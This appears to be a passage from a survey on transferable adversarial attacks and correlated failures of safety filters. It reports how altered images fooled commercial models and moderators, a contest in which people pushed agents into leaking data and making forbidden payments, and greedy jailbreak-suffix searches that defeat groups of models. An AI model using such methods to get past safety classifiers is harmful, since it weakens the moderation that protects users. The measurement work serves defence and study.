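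Two other tests do not use the similarity judge. Nie and colleagues asked six models questions about photographs and compared the replies with known answers. Average accuracy fell from 60.7% on unaltered photographs to 16.1% on altered ones. This test counts any wrong answer, so damage to the image may explain part of the fall. Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) counted how many keywords from the goal photograph appeared in each description (*Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*). Their new attack still outperformed older ones in most comparisons, so its advantage does not depend on how the judge scores descriptions.

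### Agreement between studies

All four studies tested several of the same older attacks on GPT-5.4, so readers can check whether the results repeat. The table gives the percentage success rates on GPT-5.4 at the 0.5 threshold.

| Attack | Yuan and colleagues | Wang, Ma and colleagues | Nie and colleagues | Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 23.4 | 23.0 | 29.1 | 21.9 |
| FOA-Attack | 27.3 | 27.6 | 35.0 | 29.6 |
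| M-Attack-V2 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 46.5 | 38.3 |
| MPCAttack | – | 38.3 | 43.5 | 39.0 |
| The study's own attack | 44.5 | 60.8 | 77.2 | 67.2 |

For the older attacks, three of the studies agree to within about three percentage points. Nie and colleagues' rates are consistently several points higher, perhaps because of different goal photographs or a different version of the service. The agreement is reassuring, but the studies are not fully independent. They took their source photographs from the same competition and scored success similarly, and Xiaojun Jia worked on two of them.

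The success rates for the new attacks vary much more, from 44.5% to 77.2%, even though the target has the same name throughout. As with image classifiers, a low success rate from one attack is poor evidence that a model is safe.

Some of the reported success rates may be slightly too high because researchers tuned their attacks using the same models they tested. Jia and colleagues compared settings on 100 pairs of photographs, using six commercial models, and kept the settings that worked best on average. On those models, the final attack succeeded on 85.5% of a 100-pair sample but only 75.0% of the full 1,000 pairs. The result for the five newest models is a fairer test because the researchers didn't use those models to choose the settings. Wang, Ma and colleagues chose their main settings on models with public weights, so their rates on closed models are also less likely to be too high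 for this reason.

The choice of photographs also limits the results. Jia and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues used ordinary pictures from the competition and COCO, at only 224 × 224 pixels. Yuan and colleagues note that their method is not designed for line drawings or screenshots full of text, although people often give multimodal models screenshots and scanned documents.

#### Names and versions

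A model's name in a paper may not identify the exact model tested. In Nie and colleagues' results, "Gemini 3.1" is a preview of the small Flash-Lite model, and "Claude 4.6" is Claude Sonnet 4.6. xAI's model appears in their tables as Grok 4.1 in some places and Grok 4.3 in others. Their average rate of 77.1% over ten "commercial" models includes some with public weights, such as Qwen 3.5 and Kimi K2.5. The rates on the four closed models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, ranged from 77.2% to 85.7%.

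Even a model's exact name may not identify the version that was tested. Nie and colleagues warn that updates to a service can change its answers, and that results for one version do not measure another. If a company changes its image processing but keeps the model's name, outsiders cannot repeat the original test. Researchers can still save the altered photographs and the raw answers, then resubmit the photographs later to see whether the weakness remains.

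### What the success depends on

Attack success depends heavily on the perturbation budget, as it did for image classifiers. On three commercial models, Yuan and colleagues' attack succeeded 4.0% of the time with a budget of 4/255, 28.3% with 8/255, 60.0% with 16/255 and 80.0% with 32/255. Nie and colleagues' stronger attack reached 47.7% at 8/255 on six models, so a budget that is too small for one attack may be enough for another.

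Several surrogates usually work better than one, because an example that has to fool several encoders is less likely to depend on the quirks of any one of them. When Yuan and colleagues replaced their three versions of CLIP with a single version, the success rate was only 6% on GPT-5.4, 14% on Gemini 3 Flash and 23% on Claude Opus 4.6. The success rate of Nie and colleagues' attack fell less, from an average of 81.4% with three surrogates to 60.0% with one.

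CLIP's success as a surrogate suggests that commercial models represent images in a similar way, but outsiders cannot check this directly. Nie and colleagues could compare internal representations only for models with public weights, and found that some late layers of CLIP and InternVL 3.5 were more similar to each other than the two models' final layers were. The transfer rates could arise because closed models learned similar representations from similar data or because they contain an encoder related to CLIP.

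Simple cleaning of the images helped only a little. Jia and colleagues applied six standard defences to the altered photographs before submitting them to six commercial models. The attack's success rate fell from 85.5% to 80.3% with JPEG compression, and to 58.7% with DISCO, a trained purifier and the most effective of the six. The attack was not designed to overcome any of these defences, and an attacker who expected one could probably do better, as the experiments on purifiers and image classifiers suggest.

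Turning on reasoning did not reliably help either. It raised the success rate of Yuan and colleagues' attack from 44.5% to 46.1% on GPT-5.4 and lowered it from 76.8% to 74.0% on Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers suggest that the attack corrupts the model's representation of the image before reasoning begins, so the model reasons from the wrong evidence.

### Altered images and moderation

The weakness that leads models to describe images wrongly can also affect safety decisions. Nie and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 whether images from UnsafeBench, a collection for testing safety classifiers, contained illegal activity, violence, sexual content or shocking content. On average across the four categories, GPT-5.5 recognised 76.3% of the unsafe images before the attack and 9.1% after it. For Claude Opus 4.8, the share fell from 65.7% to 1.0%. The models often justified the wrong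 decision by describing an innocent scene.

The researchers used general chat models as moderators, and the test shows that two companies' models can miss most unsafe images after an attack made without access to either. A company's own moderation system may include other checks, so the test does not measure how often such images would get through on a real platform. Shi and colleagues found transfer rates below 4% between safety classifiers, but their attack, unlike this one, was not designed to transfer.

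### Attacks written by people

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by Zou, Lin and colleagues, describes a public contest in which people tried to make AI agents break the rules set for them, for example by revealing private data or making forbidden payments. An agent is a language model that can use tools such as email or a web browser. Participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 agents in 44 scenarios, and more than 60,000 of them (about 3%) succeeded.

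The organisers then tried some of the most effective attacks on 19 models. Nearly all the models broke the rules in most scenarios within 10 to 100 attempts, and attacks often transferred between models and between tasks. Larger or more capable models were not much more resistant.

These attacks did not require a surrogate's gradients or a small change to an existing input, so their transfer suggests that language models share weaknesses in how they handle instructions, beyond any similarity in their gradients. But the organisers chose powerful attacks, so the results overstate how often an ordinary successful attack would transfer. Allowing up to 100 attempts also makes at least one success much more likely, as in tests of jailbreaks.

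## Comparing two models' scores on inputs with known answers

A transfer experiment starts with inputs that fool one model. A defender who can run both models can start instead with a fixed set of inputs whose correct labels are known, and look for the ones that both models get wrong. The comparison has five steps:

1. Collect attacks and ordinary inputs, label each one and record its type. Leave out inputs chosen because one of the two models failed on them.
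2. Run both models on every input, more than once if their answers vary.
3. Calibrate the scores.
4. Count where each model fails, separately for attacks and ordinary inputs.
5. Sort the joint failures by type.

The ordinary inputs are there to measure false alarms, since a filter that blocks everything would catch every attack.

The second step matters because some models' answers vary from run to run, as in tests of jailbreaks. In *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026), language-model safety judges changed 4.0% to 8.6% of their decisions when the researchers sent the same requests again. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026) found in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* that restarting identical copies of two decision-making models changed up to 22 of 2,400 decisions. Random changes like these usually make two models' errors look less related than they are, because the changes occur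 independently in each model.

### Calibrating the scores

Two models' scores can be distributed very differently on the same scale from 0 to 1. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares two safety classifiers trained on the same data. One writes out its reasoning before deciding, and 99.8% of its scores were at 0 or 1. The other gives a probability directly, and its scores were spread out. A score of 0.8 would be much rarer from the first classifier than from the second.

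To measure how far scores can be trusted, researchers sort a model's predictions into bands by confidence. In each band, they compare the average confidence with the share of predictions that were correct. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each band:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

If a model's average confidence in one band is 95% but 80% of those predictions are correct, that band's gap is 15 percentage points. The classifier that gives probabilities directly had a calibration error of 4.3%, and temperature scaling reduced it to 1.5%.

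Temperature scaling converts each probability p into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), divides by a constant T fitted on a separate set of labelled inputs, and converts the result back into a probability. With T = 2, a score of 0.98 becomes 0.875, while 0.5 stays at 0.5. Scaling doesn't change the order of the scores or the decisions made at a threshold of 0.5, so it changes the margins but not the number of failures. It can't help much when nearly all the scores are identical.

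A classifier can be accurate but badly calibrated, especially under attack. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine safety classifiers in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* and found they tended to be overconfident. On jailbreak prompts, WildGuard's F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, was 92.8%, but its calibration error was 34.9%. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) also reports less reliable confidence estimates from WildGuard and Qwen3Guard, two of the strongest classifiers it tested.

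Scores calibrated on ordinary messages may mislead on attacks. The calibration set should include attacks similar to those in the test, but not the same ones. Both models should also be calibrated on the same mix of attacks and ordinary messages, because what a score of 0.7 means depends on how common attacks are.

### The joint failure rate

For each attack, let E₁ be 1 if the first filter misses it and 0 if not, and define E₂ the same way for the second filter. The averages of E₁ and E₂ are the two miss rates, p₁ and p₂. The product E₁E₂ is 1 only when both filters miss, so its average is the joint failure rate J.

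If the errors were independent, J would equal p₁p₂. The error correlation ρ is the difference between J and p₁p₂, divided by the standard deviations of E₁ and E₂. A variable that is always 0 or 1 has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), so:

ρ = (J − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Solving for J gives the formula that Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use to study models that check each other's work:

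J = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The miss rates also set limits on J:

max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ J ≤ min(p₁, p₂)

The number of attacks that both filters miss can't be higher than the number the better filter misses. There may be no attacks that both miss, unless their miss rates add up to more than 100%.

Suppose filter A misses 100 of 1,000 attacks, filter B misses 50, and 30 of the misses are the same.

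| | B catches | B misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A catches | 880 | 20 | 900 |
| A misses | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

Of 1,000 inputs that should be caught, filter A misses 100, filter B misses 50, and both miss 30. If their errors were independent, both would miss about five (0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005), so the actual number is six times as high. The error correlation is (0.03 − 0.005) / √(0.09 × 0.0475), or about 0.38. Adding filter A to filter B catches only 20 of B's 50 misses, compared with about 45 if the errors were independent.

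The correlation between these two filters could be at most 0.69, rather than 1. It would reach 0.69 if A missed everything that B missed, which would make J 0.05. Gorbett and colleagues therefore also divide the correlation by its highest possible value, which here raises it from 0.38 to 0.56.

A lower correlation doesn't always mean fewer joint failures. If the defender replaced B with a filter that missed 100 attacks and had a correlation of only 0.2 with A, the new filter would still miss 28 of the attacks that A missed. Gorbett and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used pairs of language models to judge true and false claims. With one method of reading the models' internal activations, choosing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method,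 the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

Sorting the 30 joint misses by type shows which attacks both filters tend to miss. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 attacks hide a harmful request in a code. Filter A misses 70 of these, B misses 42 and both miss 29. Among the other 900 attacks, A misses 30, B misses 8 and both miss one. The joint failure rate is 3% overall, but 29% for coded requests and about 0.1% for the rest.

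Classifier performance can differ greatly between types of input. *TRACE* (2026) tests 18 safety classifiers and finds that coded requests reduced their performance more than any other type of attack tested. Kang and colleagues found that the average F1 score on Instagram content was 0.715 for hate speech but 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. These averages suggest which types to analyze separately, but they don't show whether the classifiers fail on the same texts.

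### Near misses

Failure counts don't show how close each decision was, so the next table gives both filters' calibrated scores for five attacks. Both filters use a threshold of 0.5.

| Attack | Filter A | Filter B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.95 | Both catch it |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.52 | Both catch it |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.53 | Both catch it |
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.46 | Both miss it |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.09 | Both miss it |

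The first three attacks count equally as successes, but a small change that lowered every score by 0.05 would get attack 2 past both filters and attack 3 past filter B. Attacks 4 and 5 both count as failures, but lowering both thresholds to 0.45 would stop only attack 4. It would also cause more false alarms.

Decisions with thin margins flip first partly because a decision can't change unless the score moves by at least its margin. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) proves the equivalent for classifiers with many categories, where the margin is the gap between the two highest scores. Experiments can't confirm or refute this result, since it is true of every classifier, but they can test whether real changes move most scores by similar amounts. If so, the decisions with thin margins would be the ones to flip.

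The most direct evidence comes from quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. *The Vulnerability Window* (Shewale, Kumar and Yadav, 2026) compared eight reward models with 4-bit versions of themselves. Each model scored two answers to choose the better one. Quantization barely changed one model's accuracy, from 88.41% to 88.38%, but it changed 119 of the model's 2,985 decisions, 60 from right to wrong and 59 from wrong to right.

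Across 30 combinations of model and quantization method, at least 88.9% of the changed decisions had an original margin less than twice the typical change in margin. With one common method, about 25% of the smallest model's decisions had margins that small, compared with 7% of the largest model's. In tests on held-out data, a changed decision had a smaller margin than an unchanged one 92.7% of the time.

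Blagojevich and Sunderland also found that changes were concentrated where the original model was unsure. In 2024, *Accuracy is Not All You Need* had reported the same for language models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Its results also showed that answers with thin margins were more often wrong to begin with. The pattern is weaker for language models used as judges. In one case, Shewale and colleagues expected 23.6% of decisions to change, but 37.6% did, partly because some decisions with fairly wide margins changed.

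Unlike quantization, an attacker can choose the changes that move a score most. In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) estimated the smallest pixel change that would flip a model's classification of each of 10,000 test images. This distance to the decision boundary correlated strongly with the score margin, at up to 0.86, in all but two of the adversarially trained models they studied. They cautioned that the distance may mean little for undefended models, because almost every image is easy to attack on them.

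For text, the evidence is mixed. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) measures how often safety classifiers change their decisions when a text is reworded without changing its meaning. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 changed 83% of its uncertain decisions (scores between 0.25 and 0.75), 50% of its confident "unsafe" decisions, and only 0.25% of its confident "safe" decisions. The larger Granite Guardian changed 24% of its uncertain decisions and 60% of its confident "unsafe" ones. Judging by the round figures of 50% and 60%, few texts were in the confident "unsafe" group, so those rates are rough. Still, an attack caught by a wide margin may get through after rewording.

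A model's stated confidence is not a substitute for a score. In *Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026), language-model judges always rated their confidence at 70 or higher out of 100, yet appeals to authority reversed 74% of their verdicts.

These experiments followed one model at a time, so they don't show how often a near miss on two models later becomes a failure on both. Defenders can measure this by saving the scores and rerunning the same inputs after each model update or with reworded attacks.

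### Three measures of similarity

Researchers often summarise a comparison in one number. The three measures below differ mainly in what they count as agreement.

#### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, counted how often two classifiers were both right or both wrong, and corrected for the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the observed share of inputs on which both classifiers are right or both are wrong, and c_exp is the share expected from independent classifiers with the same accuracies. Filters A and B are both right on 880 attacks and both wrong on 30, so c_obs is 0.91. c_exp is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86. Error consistency is therefore (0.91 − 0.86) / (1 − 0.86), or about 0.36, close to the correlation of 0.38.

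The researchers compared the errors of sixteen convolutional networks with one another and with people's, using unusual pictures such as line drawings. The networks' errors overlapped more than people's did. DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18 had the highest overlap score, 0.793, although their architectures are quite different. On pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, the average score was 0.331 between people but only 0.068 between people and a ResNet-50.

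#### Probabilistic agreement

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) identified two faults in error consistency. The measure counts two models as agreeing perfectly if both are always wrong, even if they never give the same wrong answer. It also ignores probabilities, so scores of 0.49 and 0.51 can count as a disagreement.

The measure CAPA uses the same formula as κ but calculates agreement from the models' probabilities. For each input, it multiplies the probabilities the two models give to each answer and adds up the products. The sum is the chance that the models would agree if each picked an answer at random according to its probabilities. The chance correction uses the average probability that each model gives to the right answer, and spreads the rest evenly over the wrong ones. For a filter with two possible answers, CAPA is the same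 as error consistency if each model's probabilities are replaced by the answer it chooses.

CAPA doesn't pick out shared near misses. For attack 1 in the table of scores, the observed agreement is 0.97 × 0.95 + 0.03 × 0.05, or about 0.92. For attack 2, it is only 0.50, although the filters' scores are almost identical. Defenders still have to list shared near misses separately.

Goel and colleagues compared 130 language models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Language models used as judges also gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy.

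#### Agreement when both are wrong

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer to questions they both get wrong, as Goodfellow and colleagues did for digit classifiers in 2014. On one set of multiple-choice questions, pairs drawn from 71 models agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong answers. On another set with 349 models, pairs agreed 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% for random choices. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

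In Kim and colleagues' data, models agreed more if they shared a developer or a base architecture. More accurate models also agreed more, even after the researchers controlled for both factors. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) also found in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* that similar methods made similar errors. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the errors of two small convolutional networks correlated strongly with each other but only weakly with those of other methods.

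| Measure | What counts as agreement | Uses probabilities | Result for yes-or-no filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error consistency | Both right or both wrong | No | Informative |
| CAPA | The same answer | Yes | Informative |
| Agreement when both are wrong | The same wrong answer | No | Always 100% |

The last measure doesn't work for yes-or-no filters, because each input has only one possible wrong answer. It also doesn't measure how often two models fail together, so two models that share a single error in 10,000 questions could score 100%.

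### Unequal accuracy, wrong labels and hard inputs

Error consistency (κ) depends on how similar the two models' accuracies are. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) showed that if two classifiers are equally accurate, κ can be read as the share of responses that one copies from the other. If their accuracies differ, κ has an upper limit below 1, which is 0.64 for filters A and B. If one classifier makes no errors, κ is zero however many the other makes.

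One remedy is to adjust the thresholds until both models flag the same share of inputs. Gorbett and colleagues did this when they compared models' written answers with readings of the models' internal activations. But the models in use keep their original thresholds, so a defender also needs to know how often both fail on the same input at those thresholds.

Small samples also make these measures imprecise. Klein and colleagues recommend bootstrapping, which draws many new samples from the test inputs, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the measure each time. In their simulations, even 400 inputs left an uncertainty range for κ about 0.2 wide. In the example of filters A and B, another 1,000 attacks of the same kind could easily produce from 20 to 40 joint misses.

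Wrong labels can make correct decisions look like joint failures. If a harmless message is labelled as an attack and both filters let it through, both are wrongly marked as having made an error. If this explains ten of the 30 joint misses, removing those messages lowers the error correlation from 0.38 to 0.29, even though only 1% of the labels are wrong. The effect is smaller when models make many real errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tests models on rough numerical estimates and flags 5.5% of the reference answers as possibly wrong. Removing the flagged items changed the models' average shared error by only 5.3%. For accurate filters, it is worth having a person check the label of every joint failure.

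It is hard to tell whether two models share a particular weakness or the inputs are simply difficult. Among the coded requests in the example, filter A missed 70% and filter B missed 42%. If their errors within that group were independent, both filters would miss about 29 of the same requests, which matches the number observed. The correlation of 0.38 comes almost entirely from both filters doing badly on this type of attack. Mixing attacks with easy ordinary inputs can likewise create a correlation that neither group has by itself.

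In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed questions of the kind Kim and colleagues had used, but allowed for each question's difficulty. The correlations between models shrank greatly, and some became slightly negative. But the researchers had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model has the same weakness, the questions that expose it look hard, and the method attributes the models' shared errors to difficulty. When the researchers estimated difficulty from OpenAI's models alone, those models' errors seemed almost uncorrelated. The correlation became visible as they added models from other companies.

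*What Makes Something Hard(er)?* (2026) similarly attributes a single model's errors to both the difficulty of the question and the model's own weaknesses. Goel and colleagues found that similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, and concluded that difficulty does not explain why more accurate models make more similar mistakes. This is compatible with Jo and colleagues' results, because difficulty could explain much of the overlap between models' mistakes without explaining why that overlap rises with accuracy.

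Comparing models with people gives a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the models alone. In Geirhos and colleagues' experiments, the networks shared many errors with one another but few with people, so the pictures can't simply have been hard for everyone. A defender can make the same comparison for attacks that both filters miss. If people or a very different model recognise them easily, replacing one of the filters may help. If nobody can recognise them reliably, another filter probably won't either.

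## Measuring shared weakness across a group of models

Many platforms run more than two filters, and an attacker may try the same input on products from many companies. In a group of more than two models, even the error correlations for every pair do not determine how often all the models fail at once.

### When every model fails

Chen (2026) proved this for groups of three or more in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*. Suppose three models each get half of all inputs wrong, and each pair gets a quarter wrong together. The table shows two such groups, tested on four equally common inputs.

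| Input | Models that fail in group 1 | Models that fail in group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | A |
| 2 | A and B | B |
| 3 | A and C | C |
| 4 | B and C | A, B and C |

In both groups, the error correlation between every pair of models is zero. But at least one model in group 1 is right on every input, while all three models in group 2 fail together on a quarter of the inputs. Three independent models would all fail on an eighth. No calculation based only on pairs can distinguish the two groups.

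An input that every filter misses gets through no matter how the defender combines their decisions. If all the models fail on the same 5% of inputs, no majority vote or other way of choosing among their answers can be right more than 95% of the time.

Chen measured this rate for 67 language models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model based on the average pairwise correlation predicted 2.1%, and one that used every pair's own correlation predicted 2.3%. The prediction was accurate for two models, but its error grew with the size of the group, and for all 67 the true rate was about 2.5 times as high as predicted (with a 90% range of 1.7 to 3.4).

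A small set of inputs that every model misclassifies would explain this pattern. Suppose this set makes up 5% of inputs, and each model fails independently on 20% of the rest. Two models then both fail on 8.8% of inputs, and ten models all fail on just over 5%. Adding more models brings the shared failure rate closer to 5% but never below it. If ten models had the same individual error rate, 24%, but failed independently on all inputs, they would all fail on fewer than one input in a million.

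Wrong labels would also make every model fail on the same items. In a test on programming problems, Chen guarded against this by keeping only problems whose accepted solution passed the checks. All eighteen models still failed on the same 5 of 63 problems.

The question format also affects how often all the models fail together. In a set of 130 multiple-choice science questions, there was no question that all 52 models got wrong. When Chen removed the options from 79 of these questions, all 18 models tested failed on 10 of them. Testing fewer models explains some of the difference, but multiple choice also lets a model guess correctly. Yes-or-no filters also choose from fixed options, but guessing protects them less because an attacker can push them all towards the same wrong answer.

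### Effective votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used a formula from survey statistics to convert correlation into a number of independent votes. If k models have errors with the same variance σ², and each pair has correlation ρ, then the average of their errors has this variance:

σ² · (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k

For n independent models, the variance would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

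n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Kohli asked nine language models from seven companies to decide, for 1,000 pairs of sentences, whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.18, independent votes. As the group grows, this number approaches 1/0.391, so even a hundred equally correlated models would be equivalent to only about 2.5 independent votes.

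The judges' individual error rates ranged from 28% to 36%. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one of the 1,000 items. They were all wrong on 51, and on 29 of those they all gave the same wrong answer. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single judge at 71.8%. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same individual strengths would have reached about 94%.

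Some of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, but that does not explain most of the correlation. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the judges were still equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes. Kohli also shuffled each judge's errors among items with similar levels of human disagreement, which reduced the average correlation to 0.060. Human disagreement is an imperfect measure of which items are hard for models, but unlike Jo and colleagues' estimates of difficulty, it doesn't depend on the models' own answers.

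The formula for effective votes uses only the average pairwise correlation, so it can't show how many inputs defeat every model. Both groups in Chen's example have three effective votes, but in one group every model fails on the same quarter of the inputs. A defender therefore needs to count these shared failures separately.

#### Choosing a more varied group

Using models from different companies reduces shared weaknesses less than one might expect. Kohli's three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.603, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each company reduced the number of effective votes from 2.18 to 1.93. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that, in simulated financial markets, two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than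 two weaker ones from the same company. Chen did find slightly higher correlations within companies than between them (0.528 against 0.459 on a mix of tasks).

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tried choosing models by the patterns in their writing. They collected 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts. To estimate how much two models' patterns overlapped, they measured how much smaller the models' answers became when compressed together instead of separately. Pairs with fewer patterns in common were less likely to choose the same wrong answer on ten unrelated benchmarks, although the relationship was modest. Groups of five models chosen this way gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than other groups of similar accuracy. The method needs no labelled data, but they tested it on ordinary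 questions, not attacks.

### Systemic adversarial robustness

All these measures use a fixed set of inputs, whereas an attacker can design new ones. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, therefore measured how many different inputs an attacker needs to defeat most of a group. They start from one original, such as a photograph or a harmful request, and consider every altered version within the perturbation budget. A model counts as defeated if at least one of the attacker's chosen versions fools it. Systemic adversarial robustness is then

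k* / M

where M is the number of models and k* is the smallest number of altered inputs that together defeat the required share of them. The researchers average the result over many originals.

Suppose a group has ten models. One altered input defeats models 1 to 6, another defeats models 5 to 9, and nothing defeats model 10. Defeating 60% of the models takes one input, so the measure is 1/10, or 0.1. Defeating 90% takes both inputs, because the second adds three models to the first six, so the measure is 0.2. If each of the nine models needed its own input, the measure at 90% would be 0.9. In either case, a white-box attack on each model separately would succeed against nine of the ten, so individual success rates cannot show the difference.

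When no set of inputs can defeat the required share of models, the researchers set the measure to 1. The measure therefore reflects individual robustness as well as shared weakness. If model 9 also resisted every attack, defeating 90% of the group would be impossible and the measure would jump from 0.2 to 1, although models 1 to 8 would share as many weaknesses as before. Groups of different sizes are also hard to compare, because the lowest possible value for a group of M models is 1/M.

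#### Finding the inputs

Checking every possible set of altered inputs would take far too long, so the researchers use a greedy algorithm, which makes the best choice it can at each step:

1. Search for one altered input that fools as many of the remaining models as possible.
2. Save that input and remove the models it fools.
3. Repeat with the models that are left until enough have been defeated.

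If the search fools none of the remaining models, the algorithm attacks one of them alone. If that fails too, it stops attacking that model. For images, the search is projected gradient descent on the remaining models' average loss. For language models, it looks for a suffix that works on all of them.

The greedy algorithm can choose more inputs than necessary. Suppose there are six models and three possible inputs, which defeat models {1, 2, 3, 4}, {1, 2, 5} and {3, 4, 6}. The last two inputs together defeat all six models, but the algorithm starts with the first because it defeats the most models. It then needs both of the others to defeat models 5 and 6, so it uses three inputs instead of two.

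Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues proved a limit on this waste. Let τ be the number of models the attacker must defeat. Suppose that each search defeats at least a fraction α of the models that the best possible input would defeat. The algorithm's count, k̂, then satisfies

k* ≤ k̂ ≤ (1 + ln τ / α) · k*

The proof tracks r, the number of models the attacker still needs to defeat. Together, the k* inputs of the ideal set could defeat all r models, so at least one of those inputs must defeat r/k* or more. Each step of the search therefore defeats at least α · r/k* models, which reduces r by at least the fraction α/k*. With nine models to defeat and a perfect search (α = 1), the attacker needs at most about 3.2 times the minimum number of inputs. With α = 0.5, the limit rises to 5.4 times.

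#### Why the strength of the attack matters

Nobody can calculate α for a real attack, because that would require knowing the best possible input. Even deciding whether a single network has any adversarial example within a budget is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. The theorem therefore limits the error from greedy choices but not the error from a weak attack.

A weak attack makes a group look more robust than it is. Suppose a weaker search on the ten-model group found only inputs that defeated three models each. It would need three inputs to defeat nine models, and the estimate would rise from 0.2 to 0.3 even though the models had not changed. If the search never defeated model 9, the estimate would be 1.

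A low estimate is therefore better evidence than a high one. The saved inputs defeat the models, so the true value is no higher than the estimate, but a high estimate may just be the result of a poor search. Researchers can compare groups only if they use the same attack on each, and even then the attack may get closer to the true value for one group than for another.

### Varied and distilled groups

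Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues first tested the measure on three groups of 20 classifiers for MNIST's handwritten digits.

| Group | What varies between models | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Low diversity | Random starting point | 98.0 |
| Medium diversity | Starting point, training samples, image distortions and training settings | 98.3 |
| High diversity | All of these and the architecture | 99.2 |

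When perturbations were limited to 0.05 of the pixel range, the high-diversity group was much more robust as a group than the other two, and it remained more robust at larger limits. Sixteen of its 20 models were convolutional networks, while the other two groups contained only simple networks with one hidden layer. The result shows a benefit from mixing architectures, but some of that benefit could come from the convolutional networks being harder to fool individually.

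#### Digit classifiers with a shared teacher

The researchers then trained the high-diversity group to imitate a single teacher, a ResNet-18 that labelled 240,000 new images of digits. As training went on, an attacker needed far fewer inputs to defeat 85% of the group, or 17 of the 20 models. The models' weaknesses had become more alike, and the models had not simply become easier to fool, since the success rate of attacks on individual models hardly changed.

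The shared teacher may not be the only cause, because all the models also trained on the same new images. To separate the two effects, researchers could train another group of models on the same images, with each model's labels coming from a different teacher.

#### Language models

Distillation also made attacks transfer better between pairs of language models in Angell and colleagues' experiments. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested whether it makes whole groups easier to attack. One group had five Qwen models and one Llama model, and the other had eight models from five companies. Each group learned from reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 and then from reasoning written by a Claude Opus model. The table gives the average number of suffixes the algorithm needed for each of 100 harmful requests.

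| Models to defeat | Original | After DeepSeek-R1 | After DeepSeek-R1 and Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 6 of 6 | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
| 3 of 6 | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.01 |
| All 8 of 8 | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |
| 4 of 8 | 2.04 | 1.49 | 1.40 |

After both rounds of training, a single suffix was nearly always enough to defeat half of the smaller group. Most of the fall came after training on Claude's reasoning for that group, and after training on DeepSeek-R1's for the larger group. Training on Claude's reasoning was always the second round, so the results can't separate the effect of the teacher from that of a second round. The same trend appeared with other attacks, which makes it less likely that the fall is specific to one method.

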